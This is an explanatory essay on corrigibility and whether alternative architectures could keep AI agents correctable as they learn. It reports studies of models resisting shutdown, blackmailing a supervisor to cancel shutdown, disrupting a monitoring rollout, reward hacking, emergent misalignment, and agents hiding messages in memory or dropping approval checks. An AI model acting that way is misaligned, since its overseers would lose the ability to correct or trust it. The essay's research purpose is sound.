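# Whether alternatives to deep learning could better guarantee that an AI agent stays corrigible as it learns

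## What corrigibility is and what it would mean to guarantee it

A corrigible AI agent lets the people in charge of it correct it, retrain it and shut it down, and it does not manipulate or obstruct them. Writers on the subject call this person or group the principal, a term borrowed from economics. Corrigibility matters because developers seldom get an agent's goal right on the first attempt, and a faulty goal does limited harm as long as someone can still fix it.

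An agent that accepts correction today may not accept it after another year of learning. Most of today's capable agents are built with deep learning, which shapes behaviour by adjusting a very large number of parameters, with no proof of what disposition will result. This raises the question of whether another way of building AI could provide a stronger guarantee.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) introduced the concept to AI research and defined it in four parts. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too. The fourth part is the hard one for an agent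 that learns, because learning changes the agent.

In a later definition, Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, requires that the agent not resist when authorised people change its initial goals and constraints. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want a more active agent, one whose overriding objective is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it.

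### Shutdownability and weakness

Shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility. A shutdownable agent stops when told to and doesn't interfere with the means of stopping it, but it can still mislead its principal about everything else it does. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) adds the requirement that makes the engineering difficult, which is that the agent must also pursue its goals competently the rest of the time. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent without this requirement, "Sleepy-Bot", which wants only to be switched off. It would shut down at once and do no work, and if somebody kept it running, it might threaten people until they switched it off.

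An AI that is too weak to resist correction can look corrigible. Harms says that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, will not prevent anyone from changing it because it is unable to, and he calls such a system correctable but not corrigible. Soares and colleagues had similarly observed ten years earlier that programmers can easily make a simple agent stop when they press a button, and that problems arise only when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, persuading the programmers not to press the button, or building another agent without one.

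*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives three possible reasons why an agent might comply with a constraint. The agent may value accepting the constraint, its architecture may make evasion impossible, or it may not be capable enough to evade it. The third reason disappears as the agent becomes more capable, and relying on the first still requires solving the problem of giving the agent the right values. That leaves architecture, but according to the paper, nobody has demonstrated an architectural solution at the level of capability that would matter.

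### Why a goal gives a reason to resist

Researchers often describe an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. Suppose an agent that schedules deliveries gets a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 0 if its managers shut it down, and there is an even chance that they will press the shutdown button. The agent can spend a little effort jamming the button, which lowers the value of its work to 9 and the chance of shutdown to one in ten.

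Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and jamming it has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. The agent therefore jams the button. Its goal of scheduling deliveries is enough to make it do this, even if it has no fear of death.

An obvious fix is to reward the agent with extra utility for shutting down when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too small, the agent still has an incentive to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent has an incentive to cause one. In the delivery example, the agent jams the button if the reward is below 7.75. Suppose it could also, for the same loss of 1 in utility, provoke its managers into pressing the button, with a 90% chance of success. It would do so if the reward were above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, it leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues suggest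 a reward equal to the most utility the agent could obtain by carrying on, which is 10 here and falls within that range.

The agent then discovers a better routing method, which raises the value of carrying on to 20 while the payment stays at 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and jamming it is worth 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 10 = 18.1. The agent therefore goes back to jamming the button, even though nobody has changed its utility function. A payment that balances the agent's incentives given what it knows can stop doing so when it learns more.

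The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal itself. An agent that maximises one utility function will usually score worse by that function if its programmers replace the function with another, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it fully understands that they always intended the other one. Thornley's theorems generalise the point about shutdown. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that cares whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the pressing, and an agent that is patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to control the button later.

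Researchers disagree about how often real systems meet such conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that the usefulness of survival for one goal does not settle how the agent will weigh them all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the argument also assumes the agent treats its goal as settled; an agent that has well-founded doubts about its goal, and correctly understands that the goal comes from humans, may want to preserve their ability to correct it. The delivery example shows that an ordinary goal can create the incentive, but not how common the incentive is.

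### Deep learning, architecture and paradigm

A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training starts from more or less random weights. The developers choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicted the next word of a text, or a reward for success at a task. For each batch of examples, a program works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, then moves every weight a little in the direction that helps. This procedure is called gradient descent, and deep learning uses it to train networks with many layers.

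Developers write the error measure and select the training examples, both of which concern outputs, but nobody writes down the goal. Many different settings of the weights give the same outputs on the training examples and different outputs elsewhere. For example, one network might defer to its principal because it values deferring, and another because deferring has earned reward so far. Which setting training reaches depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Jeremy Gillen, a safety researcher formerly at Harms's institute, argues that even if corrigibility seems simple to a person, its simplicity helps only if the inductive bias of training favours the same idea. Harms concedes that a small further change to the weights need not produce a small change in behaviour.

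The proposals for something better differ in whether they change a system's architecture or replace the whole paradigm. An architecture specifies a system's parts, what each part computes and which parts learning may change. A paradigm is the combination of architecture, learning method, tools and accumulated know-how used to build AI. A developer could change the architecture and stay within deep learning, for instance by training a network to predict the consequences of actions and keeping the goal in a separate, fixed program. Replacing the paradigm would also mean giving up much of deep learning's methods, tools and know-how.

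### Three routes of erosion

Erosion is a loss of corrigibility caused by the agent's own learning, during training or in use. It can happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

Learning can change an agent's goal. Suppose developers train an agent to defer to its principal, then train it on long programming tasks and reward it for finishing them. Gradient descent adjusts any weights that help increase the reward, and these may include the weights that made the agent defer. Researchers can only find out how often this weakens the agent's deference by running experiments on neural networks.

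Learning can also change how an agent applies its goal by changing its beliefs, even if the goal stays the same. An agent may still want to obey its principal but come to believe that its principal is, for example, the company's founder rather than the staff who now run the system. Harms lists the fragility of the link between the agent's concept of its principal and the actual people among his open problems. The delivery agent that learned a new routing method also kept its goal, since it learned only facts about its work. Preventing changes to the goal wouldn't protect against either case.

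The agent may also alter or block the process by which people correct it. It might use what it has learned about its surroundings to delete log entries that would have alerted its developers, behave well only while it is being retrained, or hand its work to a helper program that ignores shutdown commands. Self-modification, in which an agent changes its own goals, code, memory or learning procedure, makes this easier because the agent then influences what it learns next. The damage also compounds in a way that a mistaken belief does not, because the corrections that would normally fix a bad lesson no longer reach the agent.

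Continual learning happens after deployment and stores its results in the weights or in an external memory, so all of this remains possible for as long as the agent is in use.

### Four grades of assurance

Here, a guarantee is a statement, backed by a proof or a statistical bound, that a property holds whenever certain listed assumptions hold. Much of what developers can currently offer does not meet that standard.

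The weakest grade is good behaviour in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which fell to 2% once the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down. The results therefore depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Relying on such a test means assuming that real use will resemble it, that the agent does not behave differently when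 it recognises a test, and that it will not change afterwards.

Testing can put a statistical bound on how often an agent disobeys. If it obeys in 3,000 independent trials without one failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. This requires that the trials come from the same range of situations as actual use and that the testers can recognise a failure, which is hard when the agent has successfully deceived them. The bound applies only to the agent as tested, so testing must start again after further learning unless something limits how much the agent can have changed. Even a valid bound may be too loose, because an agent that fails once in a thousand decisions would fail about a thousand times in a million.

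Above this stands a proof about an idealised agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, supply a clear specimen for the case of shutdown. Let U be the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as the neutral level. They assume that the agent always shuts down when told to; that the agent's conduct leaves the human "vigilant", meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, carrying on is expected to be worse than stopping; and that stopping is never a disaster in itself, so that the expected value of U under shutdown is at least 0. The conclusion takes two steps. Whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, the human asks and the agent stops, so the human can expect at least as much as shutdown would have given:

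E[U] ≥ E[U if shut down] ≥ 0.

The proof is sound, but most of the difficulty is in its assumptions, one of which is that somebody watches the agent constantly. The result also falls short of corrigibility. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could meet all the conditions and still manipulate a person into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the net effect was positive. The theorem also applies only to a fixed policy (the agent's whole rule for choosing actions), so an agent that learns a new policy has to meet the conditions again.

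Other proofs of this grade come closer to addressing learning. Holtman proves that an added safety layer counteracts the incentive to resist in a detailed model of a utility-maximising agent. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without distorting what they finally learn. *The Veto Variable* describes this result as specific to those algorithms and true only in the limit of long learning. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned judgement about the care of others survives further learning, in a world with finitely many states. Applying any of these results to a real system requires assuming that the system resembles the model in the respects the proof uses.

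The strongest guarantee would be a proof about the running system, meaning a particular program with particular weights on particular hardware. The proof would require a specification, which states precisely which behaviours are acceptable in terms a computer can check. It may be possible to specify "shut down within one second of the signal" this way, but not yet "do not manipulate your principal". Every update to the system would need a new proof, unless one proof covered the learning procedure and every update it could make. The theorems of Soares and colleagues, Holtman, and Carey and Everitt all concern agents in mathematical models rather than running systems.

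These grades are ordered by how much each would establish if its assumptions were true. But an engineer may learn less from a proof about an idealised agent that nobody can build than from a modest statistical bound on a real one.

### The question as its authors put it

One of the research questions Harms lists as relevant to his programme is "What (competitive) architectures give the best alignment guarantees?" Alignment is broader than corrigibility and covers whether an AI has acceptable goals in general. The word "competitive" also matters, because a safe architecture that is too expensive to use will not displace an unsafe one. In a recorded debate with Harms, Gillen said he could imagine a world with "a very different AI tech stack" and a much deeper understanding, where he would think it right to engineer corrigibility into an AI rather than human values. Within the current paradigm,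 he said, the choice between those two aims makes no difference. A new technology that its makers understood as poorly as they understand neural networks would meet only the first of his two conditions.

These writers and their critics disagree about how to make AI corrigible and how difficult and urgent the problem is. Soares and colleagues want a design in which the incentive to resist never arises, and consider failure to produce corrigible agents reason enough to abandon an approach. Harms would prefer that nobody build superhuman AI yet, but argues in *0. CAST*, the introduction to his proposal, that those who go ahead should aim only for corrigibility, by whatever method they have. Gillen doubts that trial and error on poorly understood networks will achieve this. According to *The Veto Variable*, Paul Christiano thinks it plausible that training that rewards deference will settle into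 corrigibility and stay there. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the danger is less pressing for systems of intermediate ability, because developers don't need to build agents whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. Thorstad thinks that the argument that corrigibility is very hard to achieve still lacks several of its premises, and that the proposed technical solutions already reduce performance considerably.

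## How learning changes the goals of neural networks

Developers can give a neural network a new skill by training it further, but they can't choose which of its other traits will change, because its skills, beliefs and disposition to accept correction all depend on the same weights. An alternative to deep learning would have to reduce this problem, so we need to know how serious it is in today's networks.

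### Why training for one thing changes another

A toy network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its programming skill is 2a − b and its deference to its principal is a + 3b, so skill starts at 1 and deference at 4. The developers train it for skill alone. Each training step moves every weight in proportion to its effect on skill, so a step of size 0.1 raises a to 1.2 and lowers b to 0.9. Skill rises to 1.5, but deference falls to 3.9, even though the training never penalised deference.

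For any small step of size η, the side effect is approximately

change in deference ≈ η × (∇S · ∇D),

where ∇S lists each weight's effect on skill, ∇D lists each weight's effect on deference, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the example, this gives 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1 × 3) = −0.1. If deference had been 2a + b, the same step would have raised it from 3 to 3.3. If it had been a + 2b, it would have stayed at 3.

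Training a network for skill can erode its deference, though not inevitably, because both traits depend on the same weights. Some of the weight changes strengthen deference and others weaken it. If the two traits are unrelated, these effects mostly cancel out across billions of weights, so training for skill could in principle leave deference almost unchanged.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such overlap inside networks. The researchers trained models on narrow sets of examples and compared the models' activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) before and after. The directions in which training shifted the activations showed moderate to high overlap between the training examples and unrelated test questions. The original models' activations also helped predict how well the models would behave on particular questions after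 training. The side effects of an update thus seem to depend partly on what the network had already learned.

Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a network can forget its safety training in the same way, because no barrier separates the weights that make it safe from those that make it capable.

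### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a narrower set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in many models, using bad advice on various subjects and even data that looks harmless.

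In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning a model on two harmless datasets separately, one of aesthetic preferences and one of scatological ones. They collected 150 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from each resulting model, and another model scored the answers for coherence and alignment. After the aesthetic training, 54 of the 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, and after the scatological training, 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) were. For comparison, they cite a rate of 4.01% from another group's experiment with deliberately misaligned code. If harmless data can cause about as much misalignment as malicious data, developers can't prevent it simply by removing malicious examples.

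In a broader and more controlled comparison, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out items from the subject each model had been trained on. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, so fine-tuning on good answers does not always cause the effect.

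They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that goes from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% has a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The other four models fell between 0.197 and 0.236. Larger models did not consistently shift more or less than smaller ones, though the two newest models shifted least. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may reflect incompetence. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the variation between runs is unknown.

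The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be related to its unusual architecture. Most language models use a mechanism called attention in every layer to combine information from different parts of a text, but this model uses attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and a different mechanism, a state-space model, in the rest. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method had less effect on this model because the method left the state-space parts untouched. Showing that the architecture itself resists emergent misalignment would require fine-tuning those parts too, and checking that the model learned the narrow task as well as the others did.

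These experiments provide only indirect evidence about corrigibility. The eight behaviours are abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. A model could become worse on most of them and still let its developers retrain it. Deception is the most closely related to corrigibility, since a corrigible agent must not deceive its principal. It increased in every model, although only by 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B. Even Gemma-4-31B had a shift of 0.425. However, the models already scored between 46% and 70% on deception before fine-tuning. From a starting score of 60%, a shift of 0.425 is an increase of 17 percentage points.

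A developer who watches only an overall misalignment score may miss such changes. On the eight questions from Betley's original study, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero, even though their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. Training on wrong answers in mathematics also gave a rate of zero but shifted the deception score by 0.31. To find out whether training has weakened corrigibility, developers will have to test for it specifically.

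Researchers also disagree about how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment when the responses in the training data were equal in length. In its earlier experiments, a handful of good examples had seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. The paper concludes that the effect is brittle and that some of it may come from superficial features of the data or from the way researchers measure it. A brittle change may be easy to reverse, but the finding also means that an accidental feature of a dataset, one that developers are unlikely to check, can alter a model's behaviour.

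Researchers haven't agreed on a cause. Some believe that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model had already learned from its original training text. Others think the model learns the intentions its training examples imply, or that the training process itself is responsible. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation is based on a different mix of models and data, so they are hard to test against one another. Without an accepted explanation, developers can't predict which updates will be safe.

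### Learning to cheat

Emergent misalignment usually comes from training a model to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train agents, the model instead tries things and receives a reward for success. Sometimes the model earns the reward by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a working program may exploit a flaw in the tests to pass them without solving the problem.

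In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments became misaligned more broadly. According to later accounts, the models pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's training environments and model weights are not public.

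Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this effect at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version, the prompt told the models about the flaws in the tests, and in another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing those flaws. With the prompts, every model learned to cheat under most settings, but misalignment was much less consistent. In the prompted runs with the most serious misalignment, 4.0% to 6.4% of responses were misaligned on average across six tests. In the synthetic-document runs where models learned to cheat, the figure was 5.7% to 12.8%. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the two versions, one model became significantly less misaligned than before.

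Two of the six tests account for most of the effect, and they differ in what they show about corrigibility. In one, the model runs trading at a firm that will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can fabricate a violation. A 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time, which accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points in the highest average. Fabricating a violation is serious misconduct, but the victim is a colleague, and nobody in the test tries to correct the model.

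In the other test, the model learns that its developers are about to introduce a monitoring system that would detect misalignment, and it has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the plan. A corrigible agent would let the developers introduce the system. In the same runs, models tried to disrupt it between 1% and 18% of the time. These figures are some of the most direct evidence that training for an unrelated task can weaken corrigibility, though they vary a lot between models and even between runs of the same model.

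Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time. They then averaged its scores on ten measures of misalignment, including the same two scenarios. Across five runs, the models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that never learned to cheat.

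Jose and Stastny also tested inoculation prompting, a remedy that had worked in the Anthropic study. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed about the same as that of models that had never cheated. This result suggests that a model learns something different from cheating when it has permission. However, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the technique in the models they tested.

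Inoculation prompting also requires developers to control the later training, so protecting a corrigible agent from whatever it might learn in future would take a method that works in advance. Jose and Stastny tried this by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair flaws. The documents appeared to work on every ordinary check, as the model spoke well of reward hacking when asked, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debate. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the unprotected models, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Even before the model learned to cheat, the documents had made it more likely to disrupt monitoring.

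The same method did work with another set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on them reasoned more in that way once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny infer that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model in one environment, and they acknowledge that developers' own training on documents about values is probably much larger and may work better.

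The result is a warning for anyone trying to make a model corrigible, though that was not the aim of this experiment. An agent may say that it welcomes correction, repeat this under pressure and give good reasons, yet lose that willingness in its next round of training. Asking the agent about its values before that training would not have revealed the problem.

### Resistance to shutdown

In the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, three leading models usually resisted being switched off partway through a series of mathematics problems. Clear instructions almost eliminated this resistance in two of them, but Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after the instructions told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task.

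The follow-up by researchers at DeepMind makes it less likely that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Thorstad reports that the models stopped resisting when the prompt explained that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted at least as much when given this explanation. The models in the original experiment may have just prioritized finishing the task. The reason for the resistance matters little in the moment to a user who needs an agent to stop, but it affects the remedy, since clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding.

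Thorstad also objects that the experiment used a single task in which nobody would come to harm, and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern. He describes another experiment, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in which a model tried more deliberately to avoid shutdown. Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to switch the model off that afternoon. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This violates two parts of corrigibility, because the model resisted being switched off and tried to manipulate the person in charge.

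Neither experiment shows that learning made the models less willing to stop. Both tested finished models, so we don't know whether training had eroded an earlier willingness to stop or had never produced one. To measure erosion, researchers would have to run the same shutdown test on a model before and after it learned a new skill, with a control model that received harmless training. The monitoring scenario in the reward-hacking studies comes closest, but it concerns oversight rather than shutdown.

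### Learning after deployment

So far, the developers have chosen what the model learns, and they can test the result before anyone uses it because a typical model's weights stay fixed between updates. Continual learning removes both advantages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a programming assistant that updates its weights according to whether users are satisfied. Users sometimes argue when it refuses a request, often for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people, and it gradually stops refusing. The safety tests done before its release no longer show how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

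This assistant has become more compliant, but not, strictly speaking, less corrigible, since its developers might have no trouble retraining it. However, it now gives in to whoever pushes hardest, and an agent that ordinary users can talk out of a rule may not keep the rules its principal cares about.

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's values could change while it is in use. The simplest is that it learns from experience nobody has vetted. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but they have much less control over the work an agent does in use. The essay compares such an agent to people who become less honest about their time because they are paid by the hour. An agent that learns from tasks lasting several weeks may also pursue long-term results more single-mindedly, which would give it more reason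 to avoid interruption.

An agent might also reorganise its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematisation" for one version of this, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done something similar. For an AI, the process could begin when two of its goals conflict, when it faces a situation its instructions don't cover, or when its developers encourage it to reflect. Anthropic encourages Claude to reflect in its constitution, which describes the character the company wants the model to have.

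According to the essay, it probably wouldn't be easy to avoid this problem by building a corrigible agent that never questions its instructions. An agent working on a long project has to check whether each intermediate goal is still worth pursuing, so it will already be in the habit of questioning goals. It is less clear whether it would also question its reasons for obeying its principal. If it did, and if it could store its conclusions, a short period of reflection could influence everything it did afterwards.

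Values could also spread between copies of an agent through a shared memory or shared updates. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* imagines an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a note about this for later copies. The notes accumulate and eventually motivate the copies to poison the training data of future models. Values that concern long-term influence are more likely to spread this way because they give an agent a reason to pass them on.

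Changes from learning could accumulate in a harmful direction if users reward compliance, if persistence earns reward on long tasks, or if influence-seeking values spread more readily than others. Without such pressures, the changes might well cancel out, since training for skill in the toy network could lower deference, raise it or leave it unchanged. Each of these pressures is plausible, but there is little evidence of how strong they are. Redwood Research calls the spread of values through memory speculative and says that nobody has seen a clear example.

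### Memory without changes to the weights

An agent can learn without changing its weights by writing notes and reading them later. The central claim of *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) is that new beliefs can change what an agent does in pursuit of the same values. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring more about animals than before. Similarly, an AI that aims to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and would then apply the same values very differently.

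Corrigibility can change in the same way. An agent might mistake who its principal is, or record in its notes that an instruction to shut down is usually a mistake. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such conclusions without also blocking useful ones, since both come from reasoning about the agent's work. He suggested testing this by giving simple agents a memory and watching how their beliefs developed in a text-based environment.

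Since then, researchers have studied agents with memory in some detail. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey 683 papers on agents that update themselves and on related systems. They describe such an agent at time t as

A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W),

where Θ is its weights, M its memory, T its tools and skills, and W its workflows, including how it shares work with other agents. After each task, the agent receives feedback, considers possible changes to any of the four parts, selects one (or none) and carries it forward into A(t+1). An agent that never changes its weights can therefore still change in three other ways.

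Chen and colleagues' main conclusion is that an agent can cause harm by storing information that isn't harmful in itself. Suppose a manager tells a purchasing agent to skip the usual approval for one urgent order. The order arrives on time, and the agent notes that urgent orders don't need approval. Later it turns the note into a rule and shares it with other agents. Each step looks reasonable and helped with the task at hand, but the agents have removed a check that people relied on to correct them. Chen and colleagues write that an update being useful once doesn't mean agents are permitted to use it more widely.

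They also find that researchers know much more about how to block a bad influence than how to repair its effects. Deleting the purchasing agent's original note would not remove the rule based on it or the copies held by other agents. One successful example is enough to show that an attack works, but researchers testing a repair have to check every place where the influence might resurface after the agent resumes learning. There is little evidence of this kind so far.

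Some serious failures don't involve learning after deployment. Chen and colleagues mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one where self-evolution was not itself the cause. A system could be incorrigible even if its weights and memory never changed after its release.

### Bounded and readable updates

The danger of continual learning depends largely on how much an agent can change and whether people can see what it has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes updates as unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and as readable if people can inspect them, as they can with notes in plain language. An agent that keeps a limited text file of lessons is safer on both counts than one that continually rewrites its weights.

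If an agent has learned something harmful from a document, its developers can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a lesson stored in the weights. When the agent's memory is text, developers can also filter what it remembers, as well as what it reads. However, Redwood Research warns that an agent could hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and that developers may prefer a less readable memory if it works better. An agent can also copy text files more easily than its own weights, which would help it spread bad values to other systems.

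The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from the version its evaluators tested, and testing it again if it goes further, though it acknowledges that this proposal is not fully developed. Choosing what to measure is one difficulty, because a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Herd reports that checkpoint regularisation has almost eliminated catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuning, but a model that keeps its old skills may still stop accepting correction.

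Testing is also harder, because developers can run a model through thousands of artificial scenarios before release but can't easily recreate several months of real memories, in which each entry has influenced later ones. They could instead test the agent regularly while it is in use, but this would be expensive.

### Resetting and retraining

Redwood Research points out that if an agent was not badly misaligned at release but drifts later, its developers can almost always return it to its original state. They can also ask the original version to examine the memories that later copies have accumulated, keep separate memories for different groups of copies, or delete memories from time to time. However, the agent then loses some of the benefits of continual learning.

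Repeated character training would avoid some of that loss. Character training teaches a model to behave as a particular kind of assistant, with stable values and habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could give an agent a little of this training every day before it resumes work. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's values harder to override, even under extensive fine-tuning. The cycles of misalignment and realignment in *An Emergent Mirage* offer limited support for this, since they suggest that further training can realign a model more than once.

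They also suggest that what the agent learns next can change its goals for the worse again. Each round of character training updates the same weights, with no proof of what else it will change, and Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that a model can pass many checks of its beliefs and still be vulnerable to later training. Daily retraining also depends on the agent still allowing it. If an agent has learned to behave well only during retraining, or to keep its important conclusions somewhere its developers don't look, another day of character training may not change the behaviour that most needs correcting.

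## Learning rules that do not penalise being corrected

If developers keep stopping an agent partway through a task, the agent earns less reward for that task and may learn to avoid whatever led to the interruptions. Whether this happens depends partly on the learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in behaviour. Some rules count the lost reward against the actions that came before the interruption, while others ignore it.

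### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. While it lasts, the agent follows a different policy that its designers have chosen, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. In symbols, the gap

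V*(h) − V(h)

must shrink to zero as the agent learns. Here h is the agent's history, including its interruptions, V* is the future reward that the best policy would earn from that point without further interruptions, and V is what the agent's own policy would earn. This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agent does during them.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that differ in this respect. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After every step, they move the relevant estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

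Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation, even if the agent doesn't take it. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent does take, which during an interruption is the one its designers impose.

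Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by a route that passes its supervisor, who stops it half the time, or by a detour that is always worth 7. Once the robot reaches the supervisor, walking on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa's target for the route is 10 on half of the trips and 0 on the others, so its estimate settles around 5 and the robot learns to take the detour. Q-learning uses the larger value every time, so its estimate settles at 10 and the robot keeps taking the route past the supervisor.

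Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update during an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one. This version also assigns the route a value of 10.

### What the theorem requires

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink neither too quickly nor too slowly. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while gradually shifting towards the action with the highest estimated value.

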